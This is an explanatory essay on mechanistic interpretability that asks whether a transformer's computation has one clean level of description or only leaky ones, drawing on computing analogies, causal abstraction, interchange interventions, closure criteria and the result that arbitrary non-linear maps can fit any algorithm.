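# Whether a transformer's computation has one clean abstraction or a stack of leaky ones

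## Two ways to describe what a transformer computes

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, usually of text, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Engineers choose the arithmetic operations the network performs and their order, but a training procedure sets the numbers used in those operations. It adjusts these numbers, billions of them in a large model, until the network predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore calculate its output for a given text, but may still not know why it produces that output.

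The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing explanation. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, describes it as a bottom-up or reverse-engineering approach, which starts from low-level parts such as neurons. The field borrows much of its language from computing, where engineers describe the same machine as transistors, machine instructions or source code, and a programmer can work at one level and ignore the levels below it.

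Researchers disagree about whether a trained transformer has a clean level of description, meaning one whose own states and rules are enough to predict what happens at that level, even after someone changes an internal value by hand during a run. It might instead have only a stack of leaky descriptions, each useful for some purposes but failing in places because of details that appear only at a lower level.

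### Inside a transformer

Before the network runs, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every part of the network reads from this vector and can change it only by adding its result to it. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 768 entries and passes through twelve layers. The architecture reserves no entries for any particular use, so two parts can add to the same entries.

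Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP block, which works on one position at a time. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron.) Two separate calculations go on in a head: one settles where to read, the other what to copy. Write xᵢ for the residual vector at position i. The head multiplies xᵢ by a matrix Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector xⱼ at each position j up to and including i by a matrix K to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, gives a score sᵢⱼ, which is high where the two match. A function named softmax converts the scores into shares that are positive and add up to one:

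aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head then multiplies each xⱼ by two further matrices, V and O, and adds the result to the stream at position i in proportion to the shares:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

So Q and K determine where the head reads, and V and O determine what it copies from there.

The MLP block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function f to each entry of the product (for instance, setting negative numbers to zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream: x ← x + W₂ f(W₁ x). The entries of f(W₁ x) are the block's neurons. Most models also rescale the vector before each part uses it. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

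All these matrices hold the network's weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. The residual vectors, attention shares and neuron values are activations, which the network computes again for each input.

### Instruction sets and leaky abstractions

A processor's instruction set is the fixed list of operations that software can use, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another point in the program if a result is zero. Intel and AMD lay out their circuitry differently, but the same compiled program runs on both companies' chips because both implement the same instruction set. A programmer who knows the contents of memory and the next instruction can work out what memory will contain next without considering the voltages in the circuits.

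Computers have this independence because engineers design each level so that its internals stay hidden from the levels above and below, which *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* calls "abstraction segregation". Voltages in a chip fluctuate, for example, so designers leave a wide margin between the range that counts as 0 and the range that counts as 1 to keep the fluctuations from affecting the software. Nobody does the equivalent for a transformer. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software, which does a thing because a person programmed it to. He says generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. If a transformer has a level that stands on its own, training must have produced it without anyone designing it.

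Even in computers, the separation is imperfect. The usual name for these imperfections, leaks, comes from programmer Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), which states: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." One of his examples is a loop over a large two-dimensional table of numbers. Going row by row or column by column produces the same total, but one direction can take far longer.

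The cause is one level down, where the operating system divides memory into pages, often of 4,096 bytes, and may keep some of them on disk until a program needs them. When a program requests a page that isn't in memory, it triggers a page fault and waits while the system fetches the page. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns of four-byte numbers, stored row by row. A loop along the rows reaches a new page once every 1,024 numbers, while a loop down a column reaches a new page at every step, because each row fills almost ten pages. Spolsky points out that this leak affects even people who write in assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions. They are supposed to treat memory as one flat space, but some fetches take much longer than others.

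An objection to the word "all" in Spolsky's law appears in Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*. Software for arithmetic on very large integers gives the same answers whatever multiplication the hardware provides, so that abstraction does not leak. The objection holds for the answers but would fail for the running time, which depends on the hardware. Similarly, the instruction set predicts the slow loop's result perfectly but its duration badly. Whether a level is clean therefore depends on what it is used to predict, and much of the disagreement about transformers comes from this.

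### One repeated phrase at six levels

Suppose a text reads "Tamsin Orrell ran the ferry. In winter Tamsin" and, for simplicity, that each word is one token. A trained language model tends to give "Orrell" a high probability as the next token, even if the name never appeared in its training data. One can describe this in at least six ways.

A description at the level of weights consists of all the matrices and every multiplication and addition that leads from the input to the probability of "Orrell". GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. This description is complete, but it would look much the same for any other text.

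Components are the parts the architecture supplies: heads, MLP blocks and neurons. At this level, we can say that one head in an early layer always puts nearly all its attention on the previous position, and that another in a later layer puts most of its attention on "Orrell" when it reaches the second "Tamsin". From this we learn which parts are active and where they read from, but not what they transmit.

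Features fill that gap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers commonly assume that features are usually represented as directions in the space of activations. Two features matter in the example, both in the residual stream at the first "Orrell". One represents "the token here is *Orrell*", and the other, which the early head put there, represents "the token before this one was *Tamsin*".

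A circuit joins components and features into a mechanism. For example, when a text contains "Tamsin Orrell" and later repeats "Tamsin", two attention heads can work together to predict "Orrell". The early head copies each token's identity to the next position, so the key at "Orrell" records that the previous token was "Tamsin". At the second "Tamsin", the later head's query matches that key. The head then copies the identity of "Orrell" to the current position, which raises the score of "Orrell" in the output. Researchers call the later head an induction head.

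The algorithm is to find the last place where the current token occurred, take the token that followed it, and predict that token again. This description doesn't mention the attention heads and could equally describe a ten-line computer program. Behaviour is the top level of the stack and consists of what an outside observer can record, which here means that the model completes repeated phrases, how often it does so, and in what kinds of text.

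The algorithm can leak when the text is long. Suppose the later head's score for the correct position exceeds its score for every other position by 8. In a text of 100 tokens, the correct position receives a share of exp(8) / (exp(8) + 99), or about 97%. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same advantage yields only about 23%, because thousands of poor matches together outweigh one good match, and the completion may fail. We could predict this failure from a description in terms of heads and shares, but not from the algorithm alone, which contains no quantity that depends on the length of the text.

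In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed only three levels: the problem a system solves, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. He has no separate level for features and circuits, which lie between the algorithm and the machinery and are the subject of most of the argument about transformers.

### Networks as compiled programs

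*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) makes the most explicit comparison with computers. It compares a network's parameters (its weights) to a program binary, the compiled instructions that a machine runs and people struggle to read. It compares the architecture to the processor or virtual machine that runs the binary, the activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable or memory location.

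Olah uses the comparison to address whether networks can be understood at all. A network's input space has very many dimensions, and its volume grows exponentially with their number, so nobody could learn what the network does by trying out inputs. The same is true of an operating system, but engineers still reverse-engineer large programs because the code is a finite description that does not grow with the number of possible inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, "if we can somehow understand them". He concludes that the work should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and that no one should expect a short explanation at the end.

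A line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for, and a weight means nothing until one knows what it connects. Someone reverse-engineering a binary has to divide memory into separate variables and work out what each one means. Olah considers this the central task with networks too, and ranks it above finding modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but he finds a program whose memory does not divide into coherent variables "terrifying". If the features are known, he adds, each weight becomes a connection between two features, and one can consider it by itself.

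Some of the counterparts in Olah's list are more secure than others. It is close to literally true that the architecture runs the weights as a processor runs a binary, but the claim that activations divide into meaningful variables is a conjecture about what training does. Someone reverse engineering an ordinary program knows there are variables to find, because a compiler put each one somewhere in memory. Olah suggests a mechanism that might partly fill the compiler's role. Processor operations act on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information in one byte. Similarly, the non-linear function in an MLP block acts on single neurons, which makes training more likely to align features with neurons. He concedes that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers mostly attribute to superposition, the packing of more features into a space than it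 has dimensions.

He also admits that he lacks a satisfying definition of a feature. One possible definition, "a meaningful property that a person could put into words", excludes features that people do not understand. Another is "any function of the input", but this includes arbitrary mixtures, so a detector for cars and cats would count as much as a detector for cars. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed, and grants that this is fuzzy. This definition also depends on such units existing, which anyone who doubts that transformers have a clean level would dispute.

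In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wants features and circuits to be a foundation for interpretability, as assembly instructions are for programming and axioms are for mathematics. Programmers and mathematicians rarely work at that level, but they can trace a claim back to it when they need to check it. Olah expects much of the exciting work in interpretability to consist of abstractions built on top of features and circuits.

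He starts low because a top-down search easily finds false confirmation. Someone who suspects that an image model contains a dog-head detector can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts "dog head" from the activations of one layer. The probe may succeed at a layer that has no such detector, because that layer already represents snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very well. Tracing the circuit would show that the layer has no dog-head detector.

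Olah accepts that the higher abstractions can leak. He mentions the ideal gas law, which works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and he expects the finer-grained theory to predict that exception. He also accepts that a high-level theory can come first, as the study of heredity came before the discovery of DNA. He has one example from transformers where the scales connect, which is that the formation of induction heads can cause a visible bump in the curve that tracks a language model's error during training. Most of his other examples of large-scale structure come from image models, and he says that superposition has made similar structure much harder to find in language models. He calls the whole programme extremely speculative. It also depends on features accounting for a network's whole computation, which they may not do. Assembly code can settle any claim about a program because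 it leaves nothing out, but a list of features can settle claims about a network only to the extent that it is similarly complete.

### The dispute over higher levels

Jeremy Gillen, who works on the theory of AI alignment, criticized the bottom-up strategy in a short post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that when a computation is built on several levels of abstraction, understanding the low levels does little to explain the high ones. Knowing about transistors reveals little about a program, since the same program could run on a computer with a quite different arrangement of transistors. Neuroscientists have good models of single neurons but still do not know how the brain works. In an artificial network, one can change the activation function, connect neurons at random or replace small chunks with something else, and the network will still learn roughly the same high-level function as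 long as it remains trainable.

Gillen's observation about networks is weaker support than the one about transistors. A program can run on a new chip immediately, but an altered network has to be retrained. Swapping the activation function in a trained network without retraining it usually makes its predictions much worse. The observation therefore shows that many different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, but not that any one of these networks contains a middle level independent of its weights.

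In *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*, Gillen describes the ideal as understanding an AI "at an algorithmic level", where one could say, for instance, that component X passes beliefs to component Y in a certain format. He doubts that studying neurons and directions leads to that understanding.

One participant in the thread, whose own research had come up as an example of the mistake, replied that the difficulty depends on how many levels one has to cross. This person counted seven levels between transistors and the video game Tetris. About fifty years passed between Turing's founding work on computation and the game, or roughly seven years per level. A research programme that has to cross only one level faces a much smaller problem. The arithmetic is as much a joke as an estimate, but it shows that Gillen's examples all span many levels.

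Another commenter thought it likely that large networks have no abstraction above "directions and simple functions on these directions" that avoids leaking extremely badly, and credited the view to "Buck". In terms of the six levels, on this view, features and the simple operations on them may be tolerable abstractions, but circuits, algorithms and everything else above them leak too much to trust. The commenter added that it is very hard to understand a network from such small pieces, and harder still when the account of the pieces explains only a small fraction of the computing power used in training. Even so, the commenter thought low-level understanding might help a lot if combined with other work.

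An objector argued that people have fairly good abstractions for humans, animals, corporations and markets, which let them predict and sometimes change what happens. The objector would have been shocked if artificial general intelligence proved different. But the two sides had different standards for a good abstraction. The defender of the "directions" view meant "some decomposition or guide which lets you accurately predict all behavior", and did not think that humans or markets have one either. The objector accepted this definition but held that accuracy comes in degrees. Even a description in terms of directions misses rounding errors, and a version simple enough for a person to follow would miss far more. The objector was willing to give up accuracy for better predictions about situations that nobody has yet observed, especially dangerous ones.

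Both standards have problems. If a level must predict all behaviour, the instruction set fails too, because it cannot predict how long a loop will take, and the comparison with computers is no longer useful. If a level need only predict the behaviour that matters, someone has to specify that behaviour in advance, or any failure can be dismissed as an unimportant detail. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* gives a reason to be strict about this. Much of a model's complexity serves cases that no simple rule gets right, and a simplified description leaves out those cases, which are often where the risks arise. Gillen offers a more hopeful comparison with the ideal gas laws, which Olah also cites. They are a high-level model that lacks detail, yet the picture stayed basically the same when the detail was discovered. The gas laws can be trusted because physicists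 worked out where they break down, and the same would have to be done for descriptions of transformers.

### Three separate claims

People who compare transformers with computers often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

One way is to describe the architecture as an instruction set, which is almost by definition exact but uninformative. The only instructions are matrix products, softmax and a non-linear function. They work the same way on any suitable hardware, and together with the weights they determine the output up to rounding errors. But they explain very little, just as you can't learn what a particular program is for from a processor manual. *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* makes this point about circuits, using the term broadly enough to include an entire network. If a circuit and an intuitive grasp of its inputs were enough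 to interpret what goes on inside, there would be no interpretability problem, because everyone who has a network already has its circuit.

A much stronger claim is that training produces a clean and readable level above the arithmetic. The architecture allows one, since researchers can turn programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of attention and MLP blocks, into working transformer weights. Whether ordinary training produces anything similar is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a small network trained on addition and a large language model. A level could also be clean without being readable, if its earlier states perfectly predicted its later ones but its features matched no concepts that people have.

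The remaining claim is that only leaky levels exist. This is compatible with an exact instruction set at the bottom, so the fact that the arithmetic is deterministic doesn't refute it. Leaky levels can also be useful, since Spolsky's law covers software that people rely on every day. The claim is hard to prove because it is a general negative. A failed attempt to find a clean level may only mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place, but repeated failures of good attempts in the same way are stronger evidence.

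Few people hold the pure single-interface view, that one level of description could do for a transformer everything an instruction set does for a processor. Olah looks forward to many abstractions above the features, with exceptions that the lower level explains. Gillen describes algorithmic understanding as an ideal and does not claim that anyone has it. The defender of "directions and simple functions" stops at the features and expects abstractions above them to leak badly. They disagree mainly about how far a description can abstract from the arithmetic and still give reliable predictions.

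## What would make a level of description clean

To find out how far a description can move away from a transformer's arithmetic and stay reliable, researchers need a test that the description can fail. Theorists have developed two such tests, and a description can pass one and fail the other. In causal abstraction, researchers make matching changes to a system and to its high-level description, then check that the results still match. Closure requires the high-level description to predict its own future as well as the full low-level state would.

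### Matching interventions

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, take an example from Beckers and Halpern, whose 2019 work introduced the form of causal abstraction most used for neural networks. A campaign chooses its advertisements, and then 99 people vote on a petition, which needs 50 yes votes to pass. The low-level model has a variable for each person's vote. The high-level model records only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 voters and whether the petition passes.

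Suppose someone fixes the first group's total at 20. There are more than 570 million ways to pick which 20 of the 33 people vote yes, and they all have the same effect on the result, so the high-level model stays correct after the intervention. It would fail if a voter in the second group copied one particular voter in the first. Two patterns with the same total of 20 could then give different results, and explaining the difference would require the individual votes.

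Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the general requirement, with neural networks in mind. A causal model, in their sense, is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Call the low-level model L and the high-level model H. An intervention I replaces some of the rules, for instance by holding a variable at a constant, and Solve(L_I) stands for the values that all the variables of L take when it runs under I. Two maps connect the models: τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The models match exactly if, for every intervention that ω covers,

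τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I))

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome (the left side of the equation) must give the same answer as translating the intervention, applying it to the algorithm and running that (the right side). Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the equation covers ordinary correct behaviour as a special case.

In practice both maps come from a single alignment map. It assigns each variable of the algorithm a non-overlapping group of low-level variables and specifies which value of that variable each setting of the group represents. It drops low-level variables that belong to no group. If the equation holds under such a map, Geiger and colleagues call H a constructive abstraction of L. They prove that every alignment map consists of three simpler operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several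 values of a variable into one. The petition model, for example, merges 33 votes into one variable and then merges all the voting patterns that have the same total.

Groups of neurons are often the wrong units for a clean description, because a feature may be a direction that runs across many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network in which two neurons represent two binary inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs, so changing the value of one neuron disturbs both. They rotate the coordinates by 20 degrees, intervene along one of the new axes and rotate back. The rotation loses no information, so the rotated network is the same network described in different coordinates.

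Nobody can try every possible intervention on a large network, so researchers usually restrict themselves to swaps, called interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, and replace the activations that stand for one of the algorithm's variables with the activations from a run on another input, the source. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the outputs agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

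### A network that is always right and still leaks

Take three inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The algorithm computes S = a + b and outputs 1 if S + c is at least 2. The network stores h = a + b in a hidden neuron and outputs 1 if

h/2 + (a + b)/2 + c > 1.5

The alignment map pairs S with h. Half of the information about the sum reaches the output through h, and the other half reaches it directly from the inputs.

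In an ordinary run h equals a + b, so the left-hand side is a + b + c, and the network agrees with the algorithm on all 8 inputs. A swap separates the two halves. The algorithm now uses only the source's sum, while the network averages the source's sum with the base's. With 8 possible bases and 8 possible sources there are 64 ordered pairs, and these are the ways in which the network can fail:

| Base (a, b, c) | Source (a, b, c) | h after the swap | Algorithm | Network | Pairs of this kind |
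|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2, output 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, output 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2, output 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, output 0 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2, output 1 | 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5, output 0 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1, output 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, output 1 | 2 |

The network's output matches the algorithm's on 52 of the 64 pairs, which gives an IIA of 81.25%. The network gets all eight possible ordinary inputs right, so testing it on them would never show that the algorithm is the wrong account of how it gets its answers.

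Even 81.25% is misleadingly high. In 40 of the 64 pairs, the swap should leave the output unchanged, and the network gets all of these right. It gets only 12 of the other 24 right, where the swap should change the output. A network in which h had no effect would still score 40/64, or 62.5%. The choice of an average also matters. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of a family of approximate measures, in which the researcher chooses how to compare outcomes, which interventions to include and how to summarise the results. They mention an alternative by Beckers and colleagues that uses the largest error instead of the mean, and this network fails by that standard.

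The leak also depends on the alignment map. Suppose the network computed the bypassing half in a second hidden neuron, g = a + b, and the map paired S with h and g together. A swap would then replace both halves, and all 64 pairs would agree. A failed test may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong map. But the choice of map must be restricted, because without restrictions almost any algorithm can fit any network.

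A level of description can also leak without a bypass. Geiger and colleagues also describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. One hidden neuron holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a second does the same for x₂ − x₁, and a third holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half their sum. Geiger and colleagues simplify this network to an algorithm with a single yes-or-no variable, "x₁ is at least as large as x₂". The algorithm outputs x₁ if the answer is yes and x₂ if it is no.

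They present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network, and it matches every ordinary run but can fail under a swap. One example uses the base (2, 1) and the source (9, 3), and swaps the first two neurons, which carry the comparison. The first number is larger in both inputs, so the algorithm still outputs 2. In the network, the first neuron now holds 6 instead of 1, so the output is (6 + 0 + 3)/2 = 4.5, which is neither of the base's numbers. The mismatch arises because the algorithm keeps only which number is larger, while the network's output also uses the size of the difference. This happens even though no information bypasses the variable.

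### Predicting a level from itself

Scientists who study natural systems also want to know when a level stands on its own. For McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a level is well defined if there is closure. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give closure a mathematical form. Let X be the full low-level state of a system that changes over time, and let Z be a high-level state computed from X. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Z is informationally closed if

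I(past of X ; future of Z | past of Z) = 0

where "past" includes the present moment. Someone who already knows the high-level history then gains nothing from the low-level history when predicting what Z will do next. The condition refers to the whole history of Z because a high-level description may need to remember more than its present state.

Their simplest example is a system that moves at random between states 1, 2 and 3, with fixed probabilities. A high-level description that merges states 1 and 2 is closed if the chance of moving to state 3 is the same from both. If the chance is 10% from state 1 and 50% from state 2, the description leaks, because an observer who can tell these states apart will usually predict better than one who can't.

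Rosas and colleagues define causal closure by comparing two ways of sorting histories into classes. The first sorts histories of Z, putting two in the same class if they give the same odds for everything Z might do later. The second sorts histories of X, also by the odds they give for Z's future. Because it can use low-level detail, it may separate histories that look identical in Z. Z is causally closed if the two sets of classes correspond one to one, which means that every difference that matters to Z's future is visible in Z itself. They prove that a description is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed, although the first definition sounds as if it concerns causes and the second only prediction.

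Computational closure compares two abstract machines, one describing the full system X and the other describing Z. Each machine's states are the classes of histories, and it moves between them as new observations arrive. Z is computationally closed if merging states of the machine for X yields the machine for Z. Informational closure implies computational closure whenever Z depends only on the present value of X, but the reverse does not hold. The machine for Z may be a legitimate simplification of the full machine and still omit distinctions that would help to predict Z. Rosas and colleagues find computational closure more fragile than causal closure, because it can fail when the system departs from its long-run statistics, whereas causal closure does not.

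A description can be closed but useless. A description that assigns the same value to every state of the system is closed because it predicts itself perfectly. A description that tracks only a source of random noise inside the system is also closed, because nothing at any level helps to predict the noise. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge this and use the machines to identify such cases, since the machine for pure noise has a single state and computes nothing.

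### Why the two tests can disagree

The network with inputs a, b and c passes the closure test and fails the swap test. To apply the closure test, suppose the network receives fresh random inputs at every step and produces its output one step later. Let the high-level state consist of S, c and the current output. Since h always equals a + b when the network runs normally, S and c determine the next output. Learning h, or the route by which the sum reached the output, adds no information about the next output, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

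The swap test puts the network into states that it never reaches on its own, such as h = 2 when a and b are both 0. Closure depends on probabilities from the system's normal operation, which don't cover states that never occur. Rosas and colleagues warn that their causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if the system is fully observed, or equivalently if its probabilities still hold under intervention. If random faults sometimes changed h, h would carry information about the next output that a + b lacked, and the same description would no longer be closed.

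Closure therefore suits someone who wants to predict an undisturbed network, while a researcher who plans to edit its activations needs the swap test. Closure is also awkward to apply to transformers, because Rosas and colleagues assume a stationary process, whose statistics stay the same over time, and leave other processes to future work. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so the passage of a text through the layers does not meet that assumption.

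### How a processor does on both tests

For a processor, the low-level state is the voltage in every wire and storage cell. The high-level state is the contents of memory and the registers (a few small stores inside the processor), plus the address of the next instruction. The alignment map merges a range of voltages into a 0 or a 1, merges 64 cells into one register, and drops the circuitry hidden from software. Geiger and colleagues use computer hardware and assembly code as their example of an exact match, describing the assembly level as "fully precise, but less detailed".

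Programmers carry out the intervention test when they change a value in a debugger. They pause a program between two instructions, write 7 into a register and let the program continue, and it does what it would have done if it had computed the 7 itself. Closure also holds. Rosas and colleagues point out that when a program runs c = a + b, the value of c depends only on the values of a and b, not on the details of the electrons in the transistors.

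Designers leave a margin between the voltages that stand for 0 and those that stand for 1, and the map from voltages to bits assigns no value to a voltage in that margin. The definitions in Geiger and colleagues allow for such gaps.

The instruction set fails both tests if it has to predict timing. A program can read a clock and store the reading in a register. If it times Spolsky's slow loop, the reading depends partly on whether the operating system had left a page in memory or moved it to disk. The visible contents of memory and registers are then not enough to predict the reading, and the conditional mutual information rises above zero. Manufacturers avoid this problem by leaving most durations out of the instruction set, which limits it to a narrower claim that holds.

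Hardware faults are harder to define away. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, changing a stored number for no reason that the instruction set can explain. Software can also trigger faults. In some memory chips, a program that reads one row of cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in a neighbouring row, an effect known as rowhammer. Under the instruction set's rules, reading a number changes nothing else in memory, so identifying the bits at risk requires knowing the chip's physical layout. Such faults are rare enough that a processor would score almost perfectly on any graded measure, but it would fail a strict test that allows no exceptions.

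### Chains of abstractions and their internal wiring

Lorenz and Tull restate causal abstraction in category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how processes combine. They show that abstractions can be chained. If machine instructions abstract the transistors and source code abstracts the machine instructions, then source code abstracts the transistors. Geiger and colleagues note the same property for exact transformations, and Lorenz and Tull prove it for a wider family of models.

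This means that if every link in a stack of levels is exact, researchers can check each link separately and then rely on the whole chain. If the links are only approximate, their errors can add up. In a stack of six levels, which has five links, if each link agrees on 95% of interventions and the failures all fall on different interventions, the top level agrees with the bottom on only 75%.

Lorenz and Tull also make clear that a swap inserts only values that some real input produces, so passing every swap amounts to a constructive abstraction restricted to those values. In the example with inputs a, b and c, the neuron h only ever holds 0, 1 or 2, so no swap could show what the network does when h is 0.7. A researcher who steers a language model by pushing an activation well beyond its usual range is relying on behaviour that the swap test does not cover.

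Lorenz and Tull's most original proposal is a stricter standard, mechanism-level abstraction. Constructive abstraction requires only that the network and the algorithm give matching results under matching interventions. Mechanism-level abstraction also requires each rule of the algorithm to correspond to a definite piece of the network. They prove that, for deterministic models such as neural networks, a constructive abstraction meets this standard exactly when the alignment map is what they call simple. In a simple map, the part of the network that represents a variable of the algorithm can be influenced by other variables' parts only through the parts that represent its direct inputs.

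The network with inputs a, b and c breaks this condition. In the algorithm, the output's direct inputs are S and c, so in the network a and b should affect the output only through h. They also affect it directly, which can be seen from the wiring diagram without running any swaps.

The wiring condition can fail even when every swap succeeds. Suppose a network has three hidden neurons, h = a + b, g = a + b and k = −(a + b), and outputs 1 if h + g + k + c exceeds 1.5. Because g and k always cancel, swapping h has the effect that the algorithm predicts in all 64 pairs. The constructive abstraction therefore holds, with g and k among the dropped variables. But a and b are still connected to the output through g and k, bypassing h, and if someone set k to zero, the output would again depend on the bypass. The algorithm doesn't predict this because it has no counterpart to k.

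Lorenz and Tull show that one can define abstractions meeting the stricter, mechanism-level standard from the rules and the input-output behaviour alone, without mentioning interventions. They leave open whether the abstractions that people care about in practice satisfy the wiring condition. Transformers make this condition hard to satisfy because whatever a part adds to the residual stream remains available to all later layers, so information can bypass almost any single component.

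## Why the formal criteria are not enough

Both tests for a clean level take a map as given, so a researcher who may choose any map can keep looking until the test succeeds. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions any algorithm for a task passes every swap on any network that performs the task.

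### A map that fits anything

The theorem's alignment maps generalise the rotation that Geiger and colleagues used. For each layer, a function φ converts the activations into the same number of new coordinates. It must be reversible, so that no two sets of activations share the same coordinates. The researcher assigns some coordinates to the algorithm's variables and leaves others unused. The researcher then swaps values in the new coordinates, and the inverse of φ converts the result back into activations. The theorem allows any reversible function, including one that sends neighbouring points far apart.

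The theorem has five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for texts and digital images. Distinct inputs must produce distinct activations in every layer. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations must produce that output. The network must be deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. Finally, the network must already give the right answers.

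A network with two hidden neurons, u and v, shows how the proof works. The neurons copy two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if u + v exceeds 1.5, so it computes "a and b". A roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes P, a value that no part of the network computes. P is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are equal. The algorithm then outputs 1 if a is 1 and P is 0.

We number the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) from 1 to 4, and let φ map the hidden state for input n to the coordinates (n, n). We pair P with the first coordinate, reading 2 and 3 as P = 1 and 1 and 4 as P = 0. Suppose we swap P into the base (1,0) from the source (1,1). The coordinates become (4, 3), and the algorithm, with a = 1 and P = 0, outputs 1. No ordinary input produces (4, 3), so the inverse of φ can send it to any unused hidden state. We choose u = v = 5, for which the network also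 outputs 1. The opposite swap gives (3, 4), for which the algorithm outputs 0, so we send that to u = v = −5. The algorithm outputs 1 for three of the 12 such mixtures and 0 for the other nine, and there are plenty of unused hidden states that produce each output. All 16 swaps can therefore agree with the algorithm, giving an IIA of 100%.

Sutter and colleagues do the same for any number of layers, working from the first to the last. They give every hidden state that can arise without a swap in the current layer its own code number in each coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the whole state. Because distinct inputs have distinct states, the code also fixes the value of every variable in the algorithm. Swaps produce mixtures of codes. For each mixture, they look up the algorithm's output and pick a hidden state from which the rest of the network produces that output. An unused state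 of this kind is always available. Because the network is continuous, if one state leads clearly to an output, so does every state in a small region around it. That region contains uncountably many states, and the construction uses only countably many.

Of the five assumptions, the proof relies most on the one about distinct activations. It ensures that every layer contains enough information to calculate any variable anyone might propose, whether or not the network uses that variable. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies this assumption, if one ignores rounding. But this information is only a record of the input, not an algorithm, and φ performs the step from the record to the right answer. The proof therefore also depends on being allowed to use any φ at all, which is not one of the five assumptions. It fails if φ must be linear,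 because a matrix could not send each mixture to a hand-picked state.

### Networks that pass without being able to do the task

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from examples. They compared leaving the neurons as they are, applying an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and applying a reversible neural network of adjustable size. They trained the matrices and the reversible networks so that swaps would give the algorithm's answers, then measured IIA on swaps not used in training.

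Most of their results concern hierarchical equality. The network receives four short vectors and must say whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. A small network with three hidden layers learned this almost perfectly. With non-linear maps, an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fitted every layer almost perfectly. With linear maps, it fitted the earlier layers well and the third much worse, which on its own would suggest that the two equalities are present early on and gone, or at least inaccessible, by the third layer.

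They then tried a network with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. That was the best of five attempts, and it falls short of the perfect score in the theorem. For another algorithm, whose only internal variable is a copy of the first vector, the IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even on the trained network. The activations did contain the information, since they were different for each of 1.28 million random inputs. When the researchers cut the map's training set to 1,000 swaps, it fitted those with an IIA above 99%, but on the full set it never got past 55%. They concluded that the map was probably too small to learn the function that the proof describes. In practice, then, a limit on the map's size can rule out some algorithms for reasons unrelated to the network.

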